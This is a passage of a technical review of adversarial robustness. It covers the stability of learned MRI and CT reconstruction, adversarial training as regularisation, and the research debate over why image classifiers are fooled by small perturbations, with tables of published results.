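They used gradient ascent from several random starting points and kept the worst result. Total variation has no simple formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of its iterative solver and differentiated through them. They also tuned its regularisation parameter for the image experiments. In the synthetic ones they tuned it on the test set, which if anything favours the classical method.

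The study covered more than 25 networks, and the table compares two of them with total variation. The U-Net cleans up a crude first reconstruction. The iterative network alternates such cleaning with steps that make the image fit the measurements better. The ellipses are synthetic images measured through 17% of their Fourier coefficients, and the knees are real MRI scans with a similar share of coefficients kept. Errors are percentages of the image's norm, and noise levels are percentages of the norm of the noiseless measurements.

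| Method | Ellipses, no noise | Ellipses, 8% random noise | Ellipses, 8% adversarial noise | Knees, no noise | Knees, 2.5% adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4 | 5.5 | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| U-Net | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Iterative network | 1.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Under attack, the networks did about as well as total variation on the ellipse images and better on the knee images. Adversarial noise harmed all three methods far more than random noise of the same size, so this gap is not unique to networks. However, the ratio of adversarial to random harm was larger for the networks, at about 8 to 1 for the iterative network compared with 4 to 1 for total variation.

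At the highest noise level, the networks' images of ellipses contained false ellipses. Genzel and colleagues then applied total variation, a classical method, to the perturbed data they had computed to attack the iterative network, and the same false ellipses appeared. The attack had evidently put ellipse-like features into the measurements, and total variation reproduced them too. Both total variation and a network became more vulnerable when Genzel and colleagues selected Fourier coefficients along vertical lines instead of lines through the centre, even though the share of coefficients rose from 17% to 23%. With vertical lines, vertical features of the image lie closer to the kernel.

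These results refute the idea that learned reconstruction is always less stable than classical reconstruction. They are weaker evidence that it avoids hallucinations, because an ℓ2 error averaged over a whole knee image hardly changes if a tiny lesion appears or disappears. Genzel and colleagues note that even the winning networks in a public MRI competition missed some small, rare pathological features. Their search may not have found the worst perturbations, although it did detect instability in networks trained without noise.

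### Noise in the training data

Genzel and colleagues identify training on noiseless measurements as a likely cause of instability. They trained the iterative network twice on handwritten digits, once with fresh Gaussian noise added to the measurements in every epoch and once without. The error of the network trained without noise rose abruptly at about 15% adversarial noise. In a CT experiment, a U-Net trained without noise amplified distortions that were almost invisible in its crude first reconstruction. Specialists in inverse problems call testing a method on noiseless simulated data an "inverse crime", and an unstable method can look perfect on such data.

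A simpler kind of learned reconstruction shows why noise has this effect. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, study methods that multiply the data along each singular direction by one learned coefficient. Let σ be the singular value, Π the mean square of the image's component in that direction, and Δ the variance of the training noise there. The coefficient with the smallest average squared error is

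c = σΠ / (σ²Π + Δ).

Without noise, Δ is zero and c is 1/σ, so training ends in plain inversion. With noise, c is Tikhonov's factor with λ = Δ/Π, and training has chosen a separate λ for each direction. For σ = 0.01 and Π = 1, the coefficient is 100 without noise, 99 with noise of standard deviation 0.001, and 0.99 with noise of 0.1. (For general networks, noise in training acts approximately as a penalty on gradients, which a later section takes up.)

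The formula also suggests why training with noise does not guarantee stability. Too little noise leaves the coefficients close to those of plain inversion. According to Antun and colleagues, AUTOMAP was highly unstable even though its training data had white noise on the Fourier samples. Too little noise may be the reason, but other differences in design could also be responsible.

### Adversarial training as a regularisation method

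Burger and colleagues also replace the random noise with the worst possible noise. For each budget δ, they choose the coefficients that minimise the average over images u of

max over ‖e‖ ≤ δ of ‖R(Au + e) − u‖².

This is adversarial training with a reconstruction in place of a classifier. They prove that it is a convergent regularisation method in nearly the classical sense. For every positive δ the trained R is continuous, and its worst-case error, averaged over the images, goes to zero as δ does. This error covers only the part of the image that noiseless data would determine, so details in the kernel remain lost.

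The proof compares the trained coefficients with a cruder choice, 1/σ capped at 1/√δ. The trained coefficients do at least as well as this choice on the training objective. With the cap, noise of length δ adds at most δ/√δ = √δ to the error, which goes to zero as δ does. The cap damps only the directions with σ below √δ, and their total contribution to the images also goes to zero. The cap plays the same role as the bound 1/(2√λ) in Tikhonov's method.

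If the attacker can instead change every component of the data by up to δ, the best coefficients have an explicit formula. They depend on how the amplified noise δ/σ compares with the typical size of the image's component in that direction. They fully invert directions where the noise is clearly smaller and discard those where it is clearly larger. The width of the range in between depends on how much the component varies from image to image. For σ = 0.01 and a component that is always +1 or −1, the coefficient is 100 at δ = 0.001 and zero at δ = 0.1. Training on random noise of the same sizes would give 99 and 0.99. For this kind of attacker, the convergence also holds for test images from a different distribution than the training images, as long as their mean squared norm is finite.

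The assumptions are restrictive. The measurement process A must be linear and known, with singular values that approach zero, and the images must have a finite mean squared norm. Most importantly, R is linear and has only one adjustable number per singular direction. The theorem covers neither networks with nonlinear layers nor classifiers, whose adversarial training is the subject of a later section. It does show that training against an attacker can serve the same purpose as a classical penalty when the attacker's budget matches the noise.

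### Does the network need to know the noise level?

In these convergence results, the noise used in training shrinks along with the noise in the measurements. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, argue that convergence requires some dependence of this kind on the noise level. They start from Bakushinskii's theorem that no method can always converge on an unstable problem without using the noise level δ. The theorem applies to a standard trained network because the network is a fixed function of the data and does not use δ. Changing the architecture or penalising the weights still produces a fixed function, so the theorem still applies.

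Such networks can, however, solve conditionally well-posed problems, in which the solution depends continuously on the data as long as the solution belongs to some restricted set. Leonov and Lukyanenko prove that these are the only problems that standard networks can solve to any desired accuracy. Trained networks are continuous functions, and a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous. So if a sequence of networks approximates the true inverse with a worst-case error that goes to zero, the inverse must be continuous too.

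This is less restrictive than it sounds for digital images, because images with a fixed number of pixels and a limited brightness range form a closed and bounded set, and any inverse problem with a unique solution is conditionally well-posed on such a set. But continuity doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant, which could be very large. Noise can also push the data outside the set of possible noiseless measurements, where conditional well-posedness doesn't guarantee stability.

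As a remedy, they propose training a separate network for each noise level to reproduce the output of a classical regularisation method at that level. They tried this on the equations x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 4, whose smallest solution is (1, 1), with small errors in the coefficients on the left. The network receives the perturbed coefficient matrix and returns an approximate pseudo-inverse, the matrix that turns the right-hand sides into the smallest best-fitting solution. This task is extremely unstable. For example, changing the lower right entry of the diagonal matrix diag(1, 0) from 0 to a tiny h changes the same entry of the pseudo-inverse from 0 to 1/h.

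Each network was trained on 50,000 random matrices. Networks trained with regularised targets were almost as accurate as the classical method, but those trained with ordinary pseudo-inverses as targets made unacceptable errors. Neither penalising the weights nor replacing up to half of the targets with the correct pseudo-inverse solved the problem.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary networks, because the pseudo-inverses of nearly singular matrices contain very large numbers, which makes them poor training targets. The remedy of imitating Tikhonov's method also reproduces that method's errors and gives up the main advantage of learning, which is information about what real images look like.

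Leonov and Lukyanenko add that training on pairs of noisy data and true solutions does not guarantee regularisation. That is correct in general, but Burger and colleagues prove that such training does regularise their linear reconstructions, under mild conditions, if the training noise matches the real noise. In practice, knowing the noise roughly may be enough. Genzel and colleagues trained each network on a range of noise levels, without giving it the noise level of any particular measurement, and the networks still compared well with total variation tuned to each level.

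### Learning the penalty

Networks can also replace just one part of a classical method. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) compares the main families of methods. Networks that map measurements directly to images can work even if nobody knows the measurement process exactly, but they usually need a huge number of training pairs and their properties are poorly understood. Unrolled networks, which imitate a fixed number of steps of a classical algorithm, tend to need less data, but running them for more steps than in training typically causes severe artefacts.

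Another family keeps the classical objective, which adds a penalty to the mismatch with the data, and learns only the penalty. The same penalty can then serve different scanners, because the measurement process enters separately. Lunz and colleagues proposed an influential version called the adversarial regulariser. Despite the name, it involves no attacks. One collects true images and poor reconstructions, such as those from a crude inversion of noisy data. The two collections do not have to show the same objects. A network J then learns to give low values to true images and high values to poor ones, by minimising

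average of J over true images − average of J over poor reconstructions.

Without a further constraint, the network could make this difference arbitrarily negative by multiplying its output by a large number. Lunz and colleagues therefore require J to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The lowest achievable difference is then minus the Wasserstein distance between the two collections, which measures how far one would have to move the poor reconstructions to turn them into the true ones. To reconstruct an image from new data g, one minimises ‖Au − g‖² + αJ(u), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Burger and colleagues point out that, according to later work, approximating the Wasserstein distance well is not desirable, so other penalties on the gradient of J can replace the strict constraint.

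A Lipschitz constraint on the penalty does not make the reconstruction Lipschitz. Suppose an "image" is a single number u, the only true images are +1 and −1, and J(u) is the distance to the nearer of them. This J has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With the measurement 0.01u and α = 0.01, the reconstruction is close to +1 for every small positive g and close to −1 for every small negative g. An arbitrarily small change in g across zero therefore changes the reconstruction by about 2. Tikhonov's penalty avoids this because it is convex, so it has no separate minima for the solution to jump between.

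Auras and colleagues note that learned penalties may not guarantee stability or convergence without additional constraints. Some researchers build the penalty J from networks that are convex by design, but a convex penalty cannot have separate minima at +1 and −1. Others replace the penalty's step in an iterative algorithm with a trained denoiser. For the algorithm to converge, the denoiser generally must not increase the distance between any two inputs, but ordinary denoising networks can do so.

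Instead of producing a single answer, a generative model can sample many images that fit the same data. Differences between the samples show the user where the measurements leave the image uncertain, but this check is reliable only if the samples are spread widely enough. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method whose samples fit the data but cluster too tightly will still hallucinate small details.

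### Classifying a reconstructed image

Genzel and colleagues also connected a reconstruction method to a classifier of handwritten digits, as a toy model of automated diagnosis from an incomplete scan. They chose the measurement error to change the predicted digit rather than to maximise the reconstruction error. As they allowed larger measurement errors, accuracy fell from almost perfect to zero, whether a network or total variation had reconstructed the digits. In the examples they display, a person can still recognise every reconstruction as a 9. The measurement error had changed the reconstructed images only slightly, but enough to move them across the classifier's decision boundary.

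## Why do small perturbations have larger effects in high dimensions?

A photograph contains many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Each change may be too small to see, but together they can greatly change the network's output score. Researchers disagree about how much of networks' sensitivity this explains, and about whether the cause is the networks themselves or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

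### Adding up tiny changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, which earlier explanations had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear model computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, so a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the perturbation that raises the score most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. No term of w·δ is then negative, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

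A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a weight vector of that length has ℓ2 norm 1 and entries of equal size, each entry has a magnitude of about 0.0026. Changing every number in the image by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, moves the score by about 1.5 in the worst direction. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.004. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but their effects differ by a factor of √150,528, or about 388.

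Whether a change of 1.5 flips the label depends on the size of the original score. If the weights are unrelated to the photograph and its values are around 0.5, the score is typically only about 0.5. But a real difference between classes adds up across the numbers, as an attack does. If the dogs differed from the lorries by 0.1 in every number, in the direction of the weights, their scores would differ by about 39. The attacker would then have to change each number by 0.05, however many numbers there were. High dimension makes a linear model fragile when it relies on differences that are faint in each pixel, but it also makes those differences useful, because thousands of them together can separate the classes reliably.

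Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave almost linearly too, since designers choose components such as ReLU partly because near-linear networks are easier to train. To test this, they replaced w with the input gradient of the loss and perturbed each image by ε·sign(∇ₓ loss), an attack called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images at ε = 0.25. People can still read digits changed by that much, because the originals are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, another network misclassified 87% at ε = 0.1. A single linear step would be unlikely to work this well if the loss curved sharply over that distance.

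### Random noise and chosen changes

The same cancellation explains why networks tolerate random noise. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a random perturbation of length L moves the input only about L/√n towards it, so the noise must be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) also covers an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, who needs a perturbation of length about r√(n/m). When m is 1% of n, this length is about 10r, compared with about r√n for random noise.

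Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations on trained networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, trained a small convolutional network on each, and searched along the input gradient for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They added 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. In the aeroplane-versus-cat task, most images were vulnerable to small attacks, yet random perturbations ten times as long mostly failed to change the label, even though a person could barely make out the aeroplane under them.

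Their theoretical model has two classes that fill two balls of radius 1, with centres 2c apart. The best classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its equator, so almost every point is about c from the boundary. For 3,072 dimensions and c = 0.1, their bounds for evenly filled balls give the following:

- the classifier mislabels fewer than one point in a million;
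- an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but fewer than one point in a million;
- a random perturbation of length up to 1 leads to a wrong label at most about 2% of the time.

The score in this model is the position along the line through the centres, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A classifier can thus be vulnerable without being steep, as long as its margin is small relative to its Lipschitz constant. Testing with random noise doesn't reveal this vulnerability because there is a small gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues also found that noise does cause frequent errors when the classes touch.

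However, the model assumes that the classes almost coincide, which makes even the best possible classifier vulnerable. People can tell dogs from lorries under far larger perturbations. The model therefore more plausibly describes how a network behaves near its decision boundary than explains why that boundary is so close to the inputs.

Training on random noise does little to protect against attacks, because the noise's effects tend to cancel out and it rarely points in a harmful direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted ε in each pixel during training, the error under the fast gradient attack fell only from 89.4% to 86.2%. Sutton and colleagues found that even large training noise did little against attacks and considerably reduced accuracy.

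### How the input gradient grows with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs n grows, so vulnerability grows more slowly than the expression εmn suggests. Standard practice is to draw a neuron's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of order 1/√n, and the sum of the sizes of n such weights grows as √n.

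They extend this to deep networks with a first-order approximation, in which an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). They prove that this norm grows as √n, where n is the number of inputs, in networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. With the standard initial weights, the gradient's ℓ2 norm does not depend on n, so each of its n entries has a size of about 1/√n, up to a constant, and their absolute values add up to about √n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 7 times as large.

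The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero and the standard variance, are independent between layers, and are uncorrelated within a neuron. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel connects to the output through a similar set of paths. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around some layers, or any trained network, since training makes the weights depend on each other.

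Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable.

Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could undo it by averaging each block of copies. This is good evidence that the networks, rather than the images, caused the dependence on image size here. Adversarial training weakened the dependence and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point. The dependence was similar for about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, shrunk from 256 pixels a side.

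During training, the gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on test images, and this gap also grew in proportion to √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training examples, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at random initialisation.

### Networks with random weights

If that is right, theorems about random networks are relevant to trained ones. The simplest case is a single neuron with n inputs and random weights of variance 1/n. Its score for an input x is typically about ‖x‖/√n and its gradient has length about 1, so moving x by about ‖x‖/√n in the right direction brings the score to zero. For an image with 150,528 input values, this distance is about 1/388 of ‖x‖.

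Daniely and Shacham, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), proved that the same distance suffices, up to logarithmic factors, for deep, fully connected ReLU networks whose layers get narrower with depth. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) extends the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than input dimensions, and shows that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. In experiments on random networks in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the median ℓ² distance to an adversarial example stayed constant as the input dimension n grew, so it shrank as 1/√n relative to the norm of the input.

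Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that they have nearby adversarial examples too, but the proof doesn't show how to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) then proved that a single gradient step flips the label with probability at least 95%. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the step has length of order ‖x‖/√n.

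The core of the proof uses three facts about a random network, each of which holds with high probability. The score at x has absolute value at most some constant a. The gradient at x has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3. Following the gradient over that distance therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to move it past zero.

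Both results for convolutional networks are informative only when the input has many channels, meaning many numbers at each position. A colour photograph has three, so the theorems do not clearly cover it. Daniely and Mehalel also exclude ReLU, though they allow smooth versions of it.

The theorems have limited implications for trained networks. A random network has small margins because its weights are unrelated to the image, and training could in principle enlarge those margins. The theorems show that networks are not robust by default, so training has to make them robust, but they do not explain why ordinary training fails to do so.

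One earlier measurement suggests that training can make a network more sensitive. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with values around 0.5, the random-network estimate ‖x‖/√n is about 0.5, but Brau and colleagues found the boundary of a trained ResNet-56 at a distance of only 0.07. The comparison uses a single photograph, and the theorems don't specify constant factors, but it gives no clear sign that the trained network was safer than a random one. Daniely notes that other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks.

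### Does geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

A stronger claim is that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. The argument uses concentration of measure. Suppose all n values of an image are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier separates bright images from dark ones at an average brightness of 0.5. For large n, almost every image has an average very close to 0.5, and its ℓ2 distance from the boundary is typically about 0.3, whatever n is. Two such images are typically much further apart, at about √(n/6), which is 158 for n = 150,528.

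Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, generalise this to boundaries of any shape. Let a class have a probability density of at most U on the cube of all possible images, and let the classifier assign no more than half of the cube's volume to that class. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

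1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is uniform over the cube, U is 1, and the probability is at least 99.3% at ε = 1. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than 1/255.

The result depends heavily on U. If the values of a 3,072-dimensional image are uniform between 0.05 and 0.95 instead of between 0 and 1, the class fills only 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about 10¹⁴⁰. The bound then gives no information until ε exceeds 10, a clearly visible change of about 0.18 per value. Real photographs fill far less of the cube than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

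Shafahi and colleagues recognise this and prove that resolution alone need not matter. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of copies multiplies both the ℓ2 length of the image and the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to defeat the best possible classifier by b. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling. Networks were also far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on enlarged digits with about the same number of values, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the photographs.

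*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that if a classifier is robust to perturbations of length ε, then at least one class must be localised, meaning that almost all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most of order e^(−nε). For example, the points of an n-dimensional unit ball that are at least ε from its surface form a smaller ball with only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. If the classifier assigns the unit ball to a class, and the class stays at least ε from the boundary, then in high dimensions the class has to fit into a tiny fraction of the ball.

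Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is localised in its own set and rarely comes within 2ε of the sets of the others. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small set. The theorem does not give a general method for finding a robust classifier. In one of the paper's examples, the density is unbounded, so a bound of Shafahi's type gives no useful information, but a flat boundary classifies robustly. The geometric argument that adversarial examples are inevitable therefore fails for classes that are both localised and well separated. Whether the argument applies to photographs is an empirical question.

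### Changing the resolution of real images

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the assumptions on three sets of images: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, dishes of food in 30, and synthetic pictures classified by which of ten image generators made them. They estimated the space each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They expressed the volume of the box as e^(−λn). A positive λ indicates localisation, and if λ also does not shrink as n grows, the volume falls at least exponentially.

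For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and the other two sets showed the same trend. Values this large make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues negative, and so meaningless, at the distortions that attacks need in practice. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the researchers had to make most of the images by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals per class. At the largest size, the roughly 30,000 images barely outnumbered the 27,648 dimensions. Localisation is hard to doubt, but the test did not show that the classes are well separated, which Pal and colleagues' guarantee also requires.

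The main experiment shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size the researchers trained four kinds of network, each in an ordinary version and with three defences, making 192 models in total. For each model they recorded the mean squared change per value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This number fell as resolution rose, and they conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct in higher dimensions.

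The ℓ2 norm can give the opposite impression because it equals √(n × mean squared change), and the input dimension n grows 39-fold from the smallest size to the largest. The table converts four of the results.

| Task and network | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ResNet-50, ordinary training | Mean squared change (millionths) | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
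| | ℓ2 norm | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Food, ResNet-50, adversarial training | Mean squared change (millionths) | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | ℓ2 norm | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| Image generators, MobileNet, ordinary training | Mean squared change (millionths) | 7.50 | 0.973 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| | ℓ2 norm | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Image generators, MobileNet, adversarial training | Mean squared change (millionths) | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 |
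| | ℓ2 norm | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

For the adversarially trained food classifier, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 5.6 while the ℓ2 norm rose by a factor of 2.6, so at high resolution an attacker needs a larger perturbation overall but can change each pixel less on average. If resolution made no difference to robustness, the reasoning about enlarged digits implies that the ℓ2 norm would grow with the side of the image, by a factor of 6.25, and the mean squared change would stay the same. If the networks behaved like random ones, the ℓ2 norm would stay the same and the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. Both food classifiers lie between these two cases, so they lost robustness relative to the size of the image, though less than random networks would.

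The task of identifying image generators goes beyond the second case. The mean squared change fell by a factor of 92 with ordinary training and 342 with adversarial training, and even the ℓ2 norm ended lower than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where a classifier relies on weak cues, which fits the linear argument. A generator probably leaves faint traces in fine texture, and these become available only at high resolution. (The next section asks whether networks rely on such fragile patterns in photographs generally.)

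The study also found that forcing a label of the attacker's choice required only modestly more distortion, and that this extra distortion shrank in absolute terms as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes from how geometry interacts with the data or from the networks' architecture.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than to the number of pixels or the dimension of the real images. According to the paper, this set has far too many dimensions, and the more it has, the less robust the network is. Unlike the number of pixels, this dimension depends on the network, so a different training method can reduce it.

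## Does the sensitivity come from patterns in the data?

A network trained to separate dogs from lorries can use any pattern that predicts the label, not only ears and wheels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain many patterns that predict the label well, even though a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training picks up these patterns because they improve accuracy. If so, the learned function reacts strongly to small changes because small differences between images carry real information about the class. This is the main alternative to the classical explanation, in which the sensitivity is an accident of fitting a finite set of examples.

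For two classes with labels y = ±1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each image. The shortcut in the tasks of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, for example, is useful but not robust. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

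### Training on images stripped of fragile patterns

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10. They took a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and, for each training image x, recorded the activations in its last layer before the scores. They then started from a random training image, adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave the result x's label. The new image contains the patterns that the robust network responds to, while its other patterns come mostly from the random starting image and are unrelated to the label.

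The researchers then used ordinary training to fit a new network to these rebuilt images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's activations. The table gives accuracy on the original test set.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
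| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can thus produce a fairly robust network when only the images change. This counts against any theory that attributes the sensitivity to the training procedure alone. It is weaker evidence that the original images contain useful fragile patterns, because the new images were made using a robust network and may have transferred its smoothness to the new network. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

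### Training on wrong labels

The result of their other experiment is harder to explain in another way. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and labelled it with the target. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

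With random targets, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list, so all dog images, for example, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would get almost every clean test image wrong, but the fresh network still classified 43.7% correctly. On larger photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version.

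Given this result, the perturbations must have contained patterns that real members of the target class share. If the first network's sensitivity came only from accidental spikes around its training examples, a perturbation towards "lorry" would point in an accidental direction. A new network could learn to associate that direction with the label "lorry", but this would not help it classify clean photographs, because real lorries would not differ from other objects in that direction. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument.

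Shared patterns would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on wrongly labelled images they had made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

### The replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill in 2019, Goh pointed out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust patterns. If a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, pushing an image towards "cat" might raise the feature by 0.1. With random targets, this small shift is enough to link the feature to the new labels, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust patterns. This effect cannot explain the 43.7%, because in that case the robust patterns are strongly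 associated with the wrong class.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it also did well on the original test set. Wallace concluded that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the similarity. A mediocre model may label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a network trained on this mistake learns an association that helps it recognise real frogs. In both experiments, the errors are informative only because the first model had learned something true.

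Nakkiran (2019) gave a more damaging reply in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. A standard attack follows the gradient that makes one network favour the target class. Nakkiran's attack also kept ten other networks, trained separately on the same images, assigning high probability to the true class. This steers the attack away from patterns that the networks have in common. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack still fooled the network it targeted 98.6% of the time, but the examples fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

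Nakkiran then repeated the stricter wrong-label experiment. The fresh network classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly when trained with standard perturbations, and 2.5% when trained with the new ones. In the second case it gave 75.9% of the test images the label of the next class, because it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A flat boundary halfway between black and white withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, perturbations of up to 0.01 made it fail on almost every test image. Nakkiran attributes this to the large Lipschitz constant required to fit the wrong labels,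 which agrees with the theorems on noisy labels described earlier.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing accidental faults would leave the useful but fragile patterns in place, not that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns. This defence holds, but in making it they concede a good deal to the classical view. A single ordinary network contains both kinds of weakness, and none of these experiments measures how much each contributes to its sensitivity.

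### Fine detail and rough functions

Making a function smoother does not necessarily make it ignore fine detail in the image, and the fragile patterns may not be fine detail at all. The smoothness of an image describes how brightness varies from pixel to pixel, while the smoothness of a learned function describes how the score varies as the whole image changes. For example, a linear score that adds up the pixels with alternating signs responds to the finest checkerboard detail, yet its slope is the same everywhere. A score of sin(1000b), where b is the average brightness, ignores all detail but can change sign when b shifts by about 0.003.

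Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested which image frequencies cause the loss of accuracy. They perturbed images, removed every frequency above a cutoff, and then raised the cutoff step by step. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on perturbed and clean images when only low frequencies remained. Accuracy on the perturbed images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other, were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones at low frequencies. The low and middle frequencies caused much of their loss of accuracy.

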